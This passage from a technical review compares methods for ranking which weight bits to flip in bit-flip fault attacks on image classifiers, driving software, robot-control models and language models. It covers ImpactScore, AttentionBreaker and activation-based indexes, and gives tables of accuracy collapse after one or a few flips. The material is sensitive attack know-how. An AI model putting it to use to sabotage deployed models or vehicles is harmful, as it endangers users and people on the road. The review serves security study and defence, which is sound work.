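| 4 | 11 | 65,535 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 22 | 4.3×10^9 | 1.0 |
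| 6 | 44 | 1.8×10^19 | 1.0 |
| 7 (highest) | 89 | 3.4×10^38 | 1.0 |

The slope doubles from one exponent bit to the next. The actual change in the weight grows much faster than that if the bit flips from 0 to 1, and hardly grows at all if it flips from 1 to 0. For example, flipping bit 0 or bit 6 of a weight of 0.5 changes it by 0.5 in both cases, but the slope for bit 6 is 64 times as large.

At the top bit alone, mixed directions are a minor problem, because that bit is 0 in nearly every trained weight.

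Levy and colleagues also require the gradient to predict that a flip will raise the loss, so w·g must be positive for a bit that is 0 and negative for a bit that is 1. This rule depends on the gradient having the right sign over the whole change in the weight. In the logistic unit with two training examples, it rejects the disastrous flip of the top exponent bit of the weight of 0.1, because the average gradient predicts a fall in loss. It keeps the flip of the same bit in the weight of 2, which raises the average loss by only 0.59.

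### One flip in two digit classifiers

The simplest version of the search uses 128 images to compute |g·w| for every weight, applies the direction rule, and flips the top exponent bit of the highest-scoring weight. It doesn't test any flips beforehand, so the result depends on the score alone. Levy and colleagues repeated this 15 times with different images on a VGG classifier (described in the paper as both VGG-16 and VGG-19) and on a small convolutional network with 50,000 weights. The table gives the relative accuracy drop after one flip.

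| How the flip was chosen | VGG | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Highest score in the whole network | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Best layer, after measuring the loss for each | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Exhaustive search | Not run | 0.88 |

On the small network, the score worked almost as well as measuring the loss after flipping each weight's top exponent bit. Measuring the loss for the best candidate in each layer barely improved the result. The standard deviations for the whole-network score were 0.04 and 0.03, so using it led to a very damaging bit almost every time, whichever images were used.

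Hundreds of bits may be about equally damaging, so the index could reach 0.87 out of a maximum of 0.88 without finding the single worst one. The random trials allow a rough count of these bits. Fifteen random flips gave the small network an average drop of 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Those figures are almost exactly what we would expect if the network collapsed completely in 42 per cent of the trials and lost nothing in the others. That would require about one in 28 top exponent bits to be able to collapse the network alone. The trials with 35, 70 and 140 random flips imply lower rates, down to about one in 105. So, assuming that flips do not interact, roughly 500 to 1,800 of the 50,000 weights have such a bit.

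So the index had to place one of those hundreds of bits first, and it did so reliably. This is good evidence about the top of the list, but the other 49,999 weights could be poorly ordered without affecting the result. Levy and colleagues measured the loss for every one of those weights in the exhaustive search, so they could have checked the whole ranking, but they compared only the accuracy drops.

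In a further experiment, the search compared scores across bit positions. It could flip any bit that kept the weight within its original range, and it scored each exponent bit by its own slope. That range excludes nearly every flip of the top exponent bit, which leaves bit 6 with the largest slope, 44w. But bit 6 is 1 in practically every trained weight, so flipping it only sets the weight to zero. The formula therefore ranks flips that delete a weight above flips that enlarge one. Single flips chosen this way caused an average drop of 0.00 in both networks. This ranking may not be the whole cause, because perhaps neither network has any single flip within the range that does much harm. With many flips and repeated gradients, the same search did eventually ruin both networks.

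### ImpactScore and the range limit

Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by using the exact δ for each bit. Their index, ImpactScore, is

|g| × the largest |δ| that keeps the weight within its layer's range

The range runs from the smallest weight in the layer to the largest. Suppose it runs from −1 to 1 and an FP16 weight is 0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit would give 32,768, which is outside the range, so the index excludes that flip. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, a change of 1, which is the largest change any permitted flip makes. The ImpactScore is therefore |g| × 1.

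The limit keeps the altered weight inconspicuous. *TFL*, which adopts both the score and the limit, points out that the limit also helps prevent runtime errors, which enormous weights can cause. The limit caps the error of the estimate as well. In a layer with a range of −1 to 1, no permitted flip can move a weight by more than 2, so the bound on the first-order error, Mδ²/2, is at most 2M. Without the limit, a flip from 0.5 to 1.7×10^38 would raise the bound to more than 10^76 times M.

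The range limit makes gradients more informative but not accurate. For example, it would allow the sign flip of the logistic unit's larger weight, even though the first-order estimate of that flip's effect was far too small. The search therefore tries each of the 100 highest-scoring flips in the model and keeps the most damaging.

#### Ruling out most weights without scoring them

Computing ImpactScore for a language model with 14 billion weights would mean checking every permitted bit of every weight. Guo and colleagues skip nearly all of this work with an upper bound. No permitted δ can exceed R, the width of the layer's range, so no weight can score more than |g|·R.

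The search goes through each layer's weights in descending order of |g| and keeps a running list of the 100 best scores. Suppose the hundredth score is 0.5 and the next layer has a range of width 2. Scores in that layer can be at most 2|g|, so once |g| falls below 0.25, none of the remaining weights can enter the list, and the search moves to the next layer. On Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of scores to compute from 14.8 billion to 15,569.

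The shortcut produces exactly the same top 100 scores as the full calculation. It needs the range limit because, without it, a weight with a small gradient could have a δ of 10^38, and a bound that large would not rule anything out.

The shortcut removes only part of the computation, since the search must still compute and sort all the gradients. For the 14-billion-weight model, the whole run took 1,069 seconds. Computing gradients took 67 seconds and ranking took 138. Fault injection was still the slowest step, taking 788 seconds to test just the 100 shortlisted flips.

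### How many shortlisted flips were critical

Guo and colleagues tested seven language models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and SST-2, a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative in tone. Each run used 200 examples to compute the gradients and 100 to measure accuracy. A flip counted as critical if it alone pushed accuracy below the level of guessing, which is 25 per cent on MMLU and 50 per cent on SST-2. Many models fell to zero, which is possible because the scoring requires an exact match and nonsense output earns no credit. The paper reports the best of three runs.

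The models used either BF16 or INT8 weights. The INT8 models were tested with and without allowing flips in the few parameters that stay in floating point. Each row of the table covers 14 combinations of model and test. The averages in the last column count a failed search as zero.

| Bits the search could flip | Cases broken by one flip | Average number of critical single flips |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights | 14 of 14 | 32 |
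| INT8 weights and floating-point parameters | 14 of 14 | 13 |
| INT8 weights only | 11 of 14 | 4 |

The other three INT8 cases needed 3, 5 and 7 flips.

In BF16, about a third of the shortlisted bits were critical on average, but the number ranged from 7 to 62 between cases. A random list of 100 bits from billions would probably contain no critical bits, so the ranking is an excellent filter. It is much weaker as an ordering, because most of the bits it placed among the very worst were not critical.

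The low count in the last row could come from a bad ranking or from a robust set of weights, because the number of critical flips on a shortlist also depends on how many exist. Allowing flips in the floating-point parameters more than tripled the average, which suggests that the integer weights have fewer critical bits. The low count is therefore compatible with gradients being more reliable for INT8 weights, as they ought to be.

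It also does not show how many critical bits fell outside the shortlist. In one model, many of the critical flips were in a single block of weights. When Guo and colleagues excluded that block and repeated the search, they still found 18 critical flips.

In two BF16 models, flips chosen using gradients from MMLU also reduced accuracy to zero on SST-2 and on a set of mathematics problems. On school science questions, accuracy fell from 79 to 32 per cent in one model and from 83 to 41 per cent in the other. These results make ImpactScore more plausible as a measure of general vulnerability, but they cover only the most damaging flips.

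### Comparing ImpactScore with a plain gradient search

In the FP32 comparison described earlier, ImpactScore broke the model with one flip, while Guo and colleagues' adaptation of the 2019 search needed 13 flips within the range limit. Without the limit, the adapted search stopped after four flips because the loss calculation failed, with accuracy still at 73 per cent. The paper's table lists 74 critical single flips for this model, but its text gives 71.

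They repeated the comparison on two INT8 models, allowing flips in the floating-point parameters. The table gives the number of flips each search needed to bring accuracy below chance.

| Search | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | Phi-3-mini, MMLU | Phi-3-mini, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, no range limit | 3 | Failed | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient, range limit | 7 | 31 | 2 | 1 |
| ImpactScore | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

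The range limit did not consistently help the gradient search here, which is expected because most of the weights are integers and δ is already bounded. ImpactScore won or tied in every column. The multiplication by δ may not be the reason, because the original 2019 search already ranks the bits of integer weights by |g·δ|. If the adaptation kept that feature, the two methods used nearly the same score for most of the weights.

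The shortlists also differed. The 2019 search takes the best candidate from each layer, while ImpactScore takes the best 100 from the whole network, which can include dozens from one layer. Critical bits tend to cluster, so pooling candidates across layers could explain much of the gain. Running both scores on shortlists of the same size and composition would show how much of the gain comes from the score itself.

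### Keeping the sign of the estimate

ImpactScore uses absolute values, so it ignores whether a flip should raise or lower the loss. This can make its ranking misleading. Suppose the logistic unit's weights of 0.1 and 2 are in FP16 and belong to a layer with a range of −2 to 2. The largest permitted change to the weight of 0.1 multiplies it by 16, giving 1.6 and a score of 0.273 × 1.5 = 0.41. The largest permitted change to the weight of 2 is a sign flip, with a score of 0.091 × 4 = 0.36. ImpactScore ranks the change to the smaller weight first, even though that change lowers the loss by 0.09 and the sign flip raises it by 1.77.

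If the scores keep their sign, the most harmful permitted flip in the smaller weight is that of its sign bit, with an estimated rise in loss of 0.055, and the larger weight correctly ranks first. A search that tests both flips would also find the right choice, so ignoring the sign wastes only a few places on its shortlist. A defender who uses the scores directly doesn't run that test, so the ranking error remains.

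Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a signed score to attack networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The networks store their weights in INT8. For each weight, they calculate the exact δ from flipping each of the eight bits, multiply each δ by g, and keep the bit with the largest predicted harm. They then flip the highest-ranked bits together. Like the simplest search by Levy and colleagues, this method tests no candidates along the way.

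Three flips reduced one model's success rate in simulated tasks from 88 per cent to zero in 50 attempts. With 300 random flips, it succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, and the average over five random sets was 90 per cent. Three flips chosen by weight size had no effect. In a second model, 300 random flips or 100 flips chosen by weight size changed the robot's movements by about 0.004, while a normal movement measures 0.80 on the same scale. Three flips chosen by g·δ changed them by 0.83.

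These controls show that the gradient carries most of the information in INT8. Gao and colleagues did not rank flips by |g| alone, so the controls do not show what δ adds. Each output channel has its own scale, so δ differs between weights, but far less than it would in floating point.

Recomputing the gradient after each flip increased the damage somewhat. In the first model, three flips chosen from a single ranking changed the movements by 0.105, while three chosen with recomputed gradients changed them by 0.153.

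The score also depends on which quantity is differentiated to get g. For a third model, which builds up each movement in ten steps, Gao and colleagues first used the squared distance between the altered movement and the normal one. Like the divergence measure discussed earlier, that distance is at its minimum before any flip, so its gradient and every g·δ are zero. The resulting ranking was useless, and the model still succeeded in 76.7 per cent of attempts after 1,000 flips. When they instead measured movement in one fixed direction, which has a non-zero gradient at the start, about 100 flips reduced success to zero.

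### Gradient times weight in driving systems

In their driver-assistance study, Zhao and colleagues prefer (g·w)² to the raw gradient, arguing that scaling by the weight better captures how much the weight contributes to an accurate path. They do not test this preference, because they have no baseline that ranks weights by |g|.

As described earlier, sign flips in the highest-scoring weights did little harm in their simulated drives. Zhao and colleagues found similar results in a newer version of the driving software with FP16 weights. Sign flips in the top 50 weights caused no dangerous approaches to the car ahead and caused lane departures in 2.5 per cent of drives. With their method of testing individual bits, dangerous approaches occurred in 35 per cent of drives and lane departures in 50 per cent.

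Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues had earlier obtained better results with the same score in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*. They flipped two bits within one FP32 weight and compared highly ranked weights with weights drawn at random. They tested Learning by Cheating, which drives without human help, and OpenPilot, which assists a human driver. The table gives the share of simulated drives with a hazard.

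| Weight chosen from | Learning by Cheating | OpenPilot |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, at random | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Top 500 by score | 12% | 10.8% |
| Top 50 by score | 14% | 22.7% |

Neither system had a hazard without a fault. Hazard rates rise steadily towards the top of the ranking, so the score sorts the weights to some extent by how hazardous their faults are. The comparison understates the harm faults can do in OpenPilot, because OpenPilot returns control to the driver when its safety checks detect a problem. That happened in 21.4 per cent of drives with random faults and 18.3 per cent with faults in the top 50. Some random faults may have been just as severe, but the checks caught them before they led to a hazard.

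The choice of bits probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. According to Zhao and colleagues, the earlier work flipped random bits within the selected weights, while their own baseline flipped only signs. Two different bits drawn at random from 32 include an exponent bit 44 per cent of the time, and the top exponent bit about 6 per cent of the time. When Schmedding and colleagues compared types of fault within the top 500 weights of Learning by Cheating, single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards and single flips in the mantissa the fewest. The index (g·w)² cannot capture this difference, because it gives a weight the same score whichever bit flips. The index |g·δ| can, but neither study tested it.

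## Indexes built from weight size and activations

Computing a gradient requires input data, a loss and a backward pass through the whole network. Several indexes leave the gradient out or give it less influence. They rely on the size of the weight and the size of the numbers it multiplies, both of which are easier to obtain.

In floating point, flipping the sign bit or the top exponent bit usually changes a weight by a fixed multiple of its size, so the largest weights change most. Ranking weights by |w| is therefore the same as ranking them by |g·δ| if every weight has the same gradient.

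This fails for weights of 1 or more when the top exponent bit flips, because the flip either turns them into infinity or NaN, or reduces them almost to zero. A ranking by size still puts these weights first.

Galil and colleagues compared sign flips with top-exponent flips on 11 image classifiers, apparently choosing the weights by size in both cases. Oddly, the sign flips did more damage in seven of the classifiers, averaged over the first ten flips. In one vision transformer, the average relative accuracy drop was 0.995 for sign flips and 0.473 for exponent flips. This may be because the largest weights in these networks exceed 2. Flipping the top exponent bit of such a weight reduces it almost to zero, while flipping its sign changes it by twice as much.

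Language models gave the opposite result. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight, chosen by size from the early layers, reduced each of the three models in the study to zero accuracy. In one of them, a single random exponent flip was enough to cut accuracy to 6 per cent, so ranking the weights could lower it only slightly further.

For an INT8 weight, |w| says nothing about how far a flip moves it compared with other weights that share its scale.

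### Ranking by size in 48 image classifiers

The basic method of Galil and colleagues sorts weights by absolute value and reverses the signs of the largest. It needs no data and never runs the network. The version they tested most fully considers only weights in the first ten layers and flips at most one per convolution kernel. They applied it to 48 classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table counts the classifiers by relative accuracy drop.

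| Relative accuracy drop | After 1 flip | After 5 flips | After 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Above 0.90 | 5 | 15 | 26 |

In over half the classifiers, ten flips removed more than 90 per cent of the accuracy. Larger networks were not consistently harder or easier to damage. The ranking also worked on networks that locate objects in images. In one of these, a single sign flip cut the average precision from 0.38 to 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1.

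Random sign flips were far less harmful, but Galil and colleagues found 16 networks that lost at least half their accuracy after 100,000 of them.

The index is better at picking a damaging set of weights than at ordering the weights within it. One EfficientNet lost 9 per cent of its accuracy after nine flips and 98 per cent after ten, so the tenth weight either mattered far more than the nine ranked above it or did its damage only in combination with them. In 20 of the 48 classifiers, changing the sign of the top-ranked weight reduced accuracy by less than a tenth.

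The large gap between chosen and random flips can't be attributed to weight size alone, because the chosen flips came from early layers and separate kernels, while the random ones could fall anywhere in the network. Early layers contain few weights, so random flips rarely hit them. A fair control would flip random weights in the same ten layers.

The language-model experiments described earlier include such a control, with random flips limited to the same early layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 27 random flips lowered accuracy only from 78 to 70 per cent, while 2 flips chosen by weight size lowered it to zero. In Nemotron Nano, 100 random flips lowered accuracy from 94 to 92 per cent, while 32 chosen by size lowered it to zero. In these experiments, weight size clearly helps identify damaging flips even when the layers are the same.

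Galil and colleagues also compared their ranking with the 2019 gradient search on six image classifiers, and ranking by size needed fewer flips on four. In a vision transformer, for example, five flips chosen by size gave a drop of 0.993, while ten chosen by the gradient search gave 0.909. The gradient search was better on ResNet-50, with a drop of 0.997 after five flips, against 0.404 for ranking by size.

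Some figures in this comparison conflict with the full results for the 48 classifiers. For Inception-v3, the comparison lists a drop of 0.998 after two flips chosen by the size ranking, but the full results list 0.02. For ResNet-50 after eight flips, the two figures are 0.997 and 0.41. The paper also presents nearly the same comparison twice, once as a test of INT8 models and once as a test of full-precision models. The difference matters because a weight's size determines how far a sign flip moves it in floating point but not in INT8.

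### Weights in different layers

Ranking weights by size across a whole network can go wrong, as it did for ShuffleNetV2, a small image classifier. The table gives the model's relative accuracy drop when Galil and colleagues limited the ranking to different sets of layers.

| Layers ranked | 1 flip | 3 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| First 100 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
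| First 10 | 0.939 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| First 2 | 0.939 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Last 10 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

In most of the networks studied, the largest weights are in early layers. In ShuffleNetV2 the largest weights are in later layers, and reversing their signs has almost no effect. Limiting the ranking by size to the first ten layers identifies a weight whose sign flip removes 94 per cent of the network's accuracy.

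Weight size is a poor guide across layers because many different sets of weights can compute the same function. Suppose a ReLU receives an input of 1 through a weight of 0.5 and passes its output on through a weight of 0.4, so the result is 0.2. Dividing the first weight by ten and multiplying the second by ten gives 0.05 and 4. The result is unchanged for this and every other input, because a ReLU with a tenth of the input gives a tenth of the output.

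Sign flips have the same effect in both versions. Flipping the first weight switches the ReLU off and changes the result from 0.2 to 0, while flipping the second changes it from 0.2 to −0.2, which is twice as large a change. But ranking the weights by size puts the first on top in the original version and the second on top in the rescaled one.

The score |g·w| does not have this problem. When a weight becomes ten times smaller, its gradient becomes ten times larger, so the product stays the same.

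Galil and colleagues' suggested reason for starting with early layers is that every later layer processes the error. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. The layers after an error can multiply it by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. This product has more factors when the error enters early, so if most of the constants are above 1, early errors can grow more.

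That is an upper limit on the growth, and actual errors may shrink on the way. Galil and colleagues offer it only as motivation and base the rule on their measurements. The rule has exceptions. In Qwen3-4B, for example, flips chosen by size did far more damage when they could fall in any layer.

### Adding the gradient to the weight size

Das and colleagues combine size and gradient in AttentionBreaker, a method for finding critical bits in language models. Its score is

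S = α|g| + (1 − α)|w|

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the score uses only the size of the weight, and at α = 1 only the gradient. Because gradients and weights have different units, the method first rescales each to run from 0 to 1 within a layer, by subtracting the smallest absolute value and dividing by the range.

They argue that weight size should count for more in FP32, where a bit flip changes large weights the most, and that the gradient should count for more in formats with few bits.

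The logistic unit from the earlier sections fits this argument. Its weight of 0.1 has the larger gradient, and its weight of 2 has the larger size. With only two weights, rescaling sets the larger value of each quantity to 1 and the smaller to 0, so the weight of 0.1 scores α and the weight of 2 scores 1 − α. The weight of 2 should rank first for floating-point sign flips, which requires α below one half. INT8 sign bits require α above one half, because the weight of 0.1 should rank first for them.

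The experiments do not show the same pattern. In the single-layer test described earlier, on an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B, the combined score raised the loss with fewer flips than either the gradient or the size alone. When Das and colleagues varied α on the same model, 0.5 worked best, but 0 and 0.75 were close behind. Their argument suggests that α = 0, which leaves out the gradient, should do poorly in an 8-bit format. They used 0.5 in their later experiments, including those with 4-bit and three-valued weights, so they did not test whether the best α rises as precision falls.

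The full method uses the score to shortlist weights, then searches the shortlist with a genetic algorithm like the one described earlier. On LLaMA3-8B, it narrowed a shortlist of 5,872 weights to three bit flips that cut accuracy on a general-knowledge exam from 67.3 per cent to zero. A complete run with α = 0, which removes gradients from the score, ended with the same three bits.

This result shows that gradients were not needed to find those bits, but the two rankings may still differ, because the search could find the same three bits wherever they ranked among thousands of candidates.

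The rescaling may partly explain why the gradient made so little difference. If one gradient in the layer is a thousand times the typical gradient, rescaling turns it into 1 and a typical one into about 0.001. The score includes half of the rescaled gradient and half of the rescaled weight size, so every weight except the outlier is ranked almost entirely by size. Unusually large weights can cause the opposite problem by pushing all the other rescaled sizes towards zero.

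#### A sum and a product

The combined score adds the gradient and the weight size, while |g·w| multiplies them. A weight with a zero gradient therefore scores zero under |g·w| but can still rank high under the combined score. With α at 0.5, the largest weight in a layer has a combined score of at least 0.5 even if its gradient is zero. A weight with a rescaled gradient of 0.6 and a rescaled size of 0.3 scores 0.45. Multiplying the rescaled values reverses the order, because the products are 0 and 0.18.

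A weight that feeds a ReLU that is off for every example has a gradient of zero, but a large flip may switch the unit on. A sum can put such a weight on the shortlist if the weight is large, while a product never can. In other cases a zero gradient is a good reason to ignore a weight. If a unit's output never reaches the rest of the network, no flip in its incoming weights can change the loss (unless it produces infinity or NaN), but the sum still gives the largest of these weights a high score.

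The score therefore cannot be used to tell which large, high-scoring weights are dangerous and which are harmless. The sum is better suited to a method that tests the weights it shortlists than to one that protects the top weights without further checks.

The ranking given by a sum also depends on the scale of each term. Multiplying all the gradients by ten could reorder the sums but not the products. Rescaling the terms prevents this, but then a change in one extreme gradient can reorder other weights even if their own values stay the same.

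### The exact change in a layer's output

The inputs to a weight offer another source of information, and they are available from a forward pass alone. A linear layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of its inputs:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Aⱼ

Here Aⱼ is input number j and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to output i. If a flip changes this one weight by δ, every other term in the sum stays the same, so the output changes by

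Δyᵢ = δ·Aⱼ

No other output of the layer changes. Apart from rounding and overflow, the formula is exact for any finite δ.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Aⱼ has a value for each token. The norm ‖Aⱼ‖ measures the overall size of these values and is the square root of the sum of their squares. When the weight changes by δ, the change in output i across all the tokens has a norm of |δ|·‖Aⱼ‖. For example, if input j is 3, 0 and 4 for three tokens, its norm is 5. Flipping the sign of a weight of 0.2 gives δ = −0.4, which changes the output by −1.2, 0 and −1.6. These changes have a norm of 2, which equals 0.4 × 5.

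Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, propose a Weight Vulnerability Index of nearly this form:

Iᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ|·‖Aⱼ‖

The index comes from the observation that language models contain a few activations with extreme values, and from pruning research, which found that strongly activated units matter most. A floating-point sign flip has |δ| = 2|Wᵢⱼ|, so by the derivation above, the norm of the change in the layer's output is twice the index. The index therefore ranks a layer's weights correctly by the size of that change.

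In the logistic unit, the index is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for the smaller weight and 2 × 1 = 2 for the larger. Flipping a weight's sign changes z, the sum before the logistic function, by twice the index, which is 0.6 for the smaller weight and 4 for the larger. The flip with the larger index does more damage.

#### The index in INT8

A sign-bit flip moves every INT8 weight by 128 steps, so with a scale of s the norm of the change in the output is

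128·s·‖Aⱼ‖

The weight's own size does not appear. Among weights that share a scale, ‖Aⱼ‖ alone gives the correct order, with all the weights on one input ranking equally, so multiplying by |Wᵢⱼ| can only make the ranking worse. In the INT8 version of the logistic unit, the index still scores the weight of 2 about seven times as high as the weight of 0.1, although the flip in the weight of 0.1 changes z three times as much.

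Almalky and colleagues nevertheless tested the index on INT8 and INT4 models, where it found damaging bits. One reason is that the index is never larger than the norm of the change in the output when the sign bit flips. An 8-bit integer has magnitude at most 128, so |Wᵢⱼ| is at most 128·s, which is the amount the flip changes the weight. A high index therefore guarantees that flipping the sign bit will change the output substantially.

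A low index does not guarantee that flipping a bit in the weight will have little effect. A weight of zero has an index of zero, but flipping its sign bit changes it by as much as it would any other weight with the same scale. In INT8, the index can therefore help a search find good candidates, but it can also mislead a defender into thinking the lowest-ranked weights are safe.

Weight size can be more informative when each row of the weight matrix has its own scale. A row with one very large weight needs a large scale, so every sign-bit flip in that row changes a weight by a large amount. Ranking weights by size will locate the row, but only the large weight will rank high, even though a flip moves every other weight in the row just as far.

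Weight size alone can fail completely as an index in INT8, as Gao and colleagues found with networks that control robots. Those networks had a separate scale for each output channel, so large weights did indicate rows with large quantization steps, but ranking weights by size took no account of the inputs.

### Choosing a layer by its activations

The Weight Vulnerability Index compares weights within one layer. To choose the layer, Almalky and colleagues use a Layer Vulnerability Index:

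|σ(hₗ) − σ(hₗ₋₁)|

Here hₗ₋₁ is the set of activations that enter layer l, hₗ is the set that leaves it, and σ is the standard deviation. The method picks the layer with the largest difference. Suppose the activations 1, −1, 1 and −1 enter a layer and 100, −1, 1 and −1 leave it. The one extreme activation raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 43, so the index is about 42.

Almalky and colleagues reason that a change in a layer's weights could shift the output further if the layer already changes the spread of the activations a lot. This is plausible for layers that create extreme activations, since their weights must be large or must multiply large inputs. But the index measures what the layer does before any flip. A layer that rearranges its inputs without changing their spread has an index of zero, even if the rest of the network depends on that arrangement. The index also depends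 on the overall scale of the activations, which a later normalisation layer may remove.

#### Tests on six language models

Almalky and colleagues tested the two indexes together on six language models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They computed both indexes from a public set of school science questions, then flipped the top bit of each of the highest-ranked weights in the chosen layer, one at a time. They made the most damaging flip permanent and repeated this until accuracy on the questions fell to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, or stopped falling.

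The 8-bit models needed between 1 and 16 flips. The table gives results for the four models tested in 4-bit form. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam described earlier, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model | Flips | Perplexity before and after | MMLU accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 13.8, 665 | 39.5%, 23.5% |
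| Llama 2 13B | 12 | 11.4, 4,074 | 50.1%, 23.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 16.9, 236,807 | 41.4%, 24.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 13.8, 139 | 56.9%, 22.9% |

The flips, chosen using only the science questions, also ruined performance on the other tests. Repeating the selection with four different datasets gave nearly the same weights each time. In the larger Llama 2 model, some datasets added further weights, but the first two stayed the same. This stability is an advantage over gradient searches, whose choices can depend heavily on the sample of inputs, as Yao and colleagues found in image classifiers.

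The results show that the combined method works, but they don't isolate the value of either index. The method tests every shortlisted flip, so a moderately good shortlist would be enough. Almalky and colleagues compare the access and memory their method requires with those of gradient-based searches, and describe the earlier searches as about equally effective. They don't test a gradient ranking on the same layer with a shortlist of the same length. They also don't compare the Weight Vulnerability Index with ‖Aⱼ‖ alone, which should rank sign-bit flips better wherever the weights share a scale.

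The paper's search uses less memory than a gradient-based search because it doesn't have to store gradients, but how much less is uncertain. For an 8-billion-weight model, the paper estimates about 34 GB for its own search and 68 GB for a gradient-based one, a factor of two. Elsewhere it puts the saving at a factor of eight to ten.

The method searches only the layer with the highest index, so it also misses any critical bits in other layers. Guo and colleagues found many critical bits in one block and others outside it.

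### Filter norms

In a convolutional network, a filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2024), in *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information*, rank whole filters before choosing a weight. They take the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each filter, called its L2 norm, and divide it by the number of weights:

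filter score = ‖F‖ / n

They use the norm because filters with larger weights tend to produce larger activations, which affect the final output more. They divide it by n because larger filters have larger norms. In a VGG-16 classifier, the norm was typically about 0.6 in a layer with 256 input channels and 0.1 in a layer with 64.

Dividing by n overcorrects for filter size. If the weights in a filter have a typical size r, the norm is about r√n, so the score is about r/√n. Dividing by √n instead would give about r. With 3-by-3 kernels, a filter in the first layer of a colour-image classifier has 3 input channels and 27 weights, while one with 256 input channels has 2,304 weights. If their weights have the same typical size, the first filter scores about nine times as high. The index therefore tends to give higher scores to small filters, which are common in early layers. This resembles the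 explicit early-layer rule of Galil and colleagues and may account for some of the index's success.

After choosing the filter, Ghavami and colleagues flip the top bit of its largest weight, recalculate the score and repeat. They work with quantized weights and assume that the filter's largest weight is close to the limit of the range. For example, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight stored as 120 gives −8. The flip nearly deletes the weight, which reduces the filter's norm as they intend.

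Deleting the largest weight may be no better than changing another weight in the filter. The models use one scale per layer, so flipping the top bit changes any weight in the filter by the same amount, 128 steps. A stored 0 would become −128 and change the filter's output just as much if its input had the same norm. The size of δ therefore gives no reason to prefer one weight in the filter over another, although the choice of filter may still be useful if later layers depend most on filters with large outputs.

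The main advantage of the index is that it still works when some of the weight bits are unknown. Ghavami and colleagues tested it on incomplete copies of networks, filling in the unknown bits so that each weight was as close to zero as possible. With 80 per cent of a MobileNetV2 recovered, 20 flips reduced its accuracy from 69.84 to 9 per cent. With 60 per cent recovered, 20 flips reduced it only to 50 per cent. A gradient search succeeded on a complete copy but failed on the incomplete ones.

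Each gradient depends on the weights of the whole network, so errors anywhere in the copy can corrupt all the gradients. But a filter's norm depends only on the weights in that filter, and the largest weights will probably still look large with a few bits missing.

### What later layers do with the change

A filter norm computed without the rest of the network doesn't reflect how later layers use the filter's output. Weight size and the Weight Vulnerability Index have the same limitation. Even when the index gives the exact change in a layer's output, the effect on the loss depends on the later layers.

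Suppose, for example, that a linear layer has two outputs, which feed a logistic unit through weights of 1 and 0.01. The unit starts at z = 2.3, with a loss of 0.096. One weight into the first output is 0.5, and one weight into the second is 1. Both weights multiply an input of 2.

| | Weight 0.5, first output | Weight 1, second output |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Vulnerability Index | 1 | 2 |
| Change in the layer's output after a sign flip | −2 | −4 |
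| Change in z | −2 | −0.04 |
| Rise in loss | 0.459 | 0.004 |

For both flips, the index is exactly half the size of the change in the layer's output. But the flip it ranks first does less than a hundredth as much damage as the other, because it changes the second output, which has almost no effect on the next layer.

The gradient contains the missing information. For one token, the gradient of a weight is its input Aⱼ times the slope of the loss with respect to the output yᵢ, so the first-order estimate g·δ is the exact change in the output, δ·Aⱼ, times that slope. In the example, the estimate is 0.182 for the first flip and 0.0036 for the second. The first estimate is less than half the true value, but the two flips are ranked correctly.

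The Weight Vulnerability Index is |g·w| without the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a floating-point sign flip, omitting this slope removes the error from extrapolating it too far, but also discards all information about which outputs matter. With many tokens, the two measures also differ because positive and negative slopes can cancel when the gradient sums over tokens, whereas the norm ‖Aⱼ‖ counts every token.

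For very large weight changes, neither the gradient nor the exact change in the output predicts the damage well. This is because later normalisation layers can make changes of very different sizes look almost the same, and ReLUs can block a change altogether.

The layer rules can be seen as partial substitutes for this knowledge. Limiting the ranking to early layers assumes that errors usually grow as they pass through the network. The Layer Vulnerability Index estimates a layer's sensitivity from its activations before any flip. Das and colleagues measure sensitivity by flipping the top bits of a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring weights in one layer, recording the loss, and restoring the weights before moving on to the next layer. This takes only one measurement per layer, and each measurement includes how later layers change the errors. In LLaMA3-8B the losses varied widely between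 layers, and keeping the five most sensitive layers reduced the candidates from about 8 billion weights to 210 million.

However, each measurement covers many flips at once, so a layer could score high because it contains a few critical weights or because thousands of small errors add up. It could also score low because the ranking within the layer missed its critical weights.

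## Measuring the damage directly and testing an index against it

Fault injection runs the network with the altered weight and measures the damage that an index only predicts. The result therefore includes the effects of every slope that changes as the weight changes, every unit that switches on and every later layer that shrinks the error. But it holds only for the examples and the measure of damage used. For example, a flip that ruins a model's arithmetic may leave its score on a reading test unchanged.

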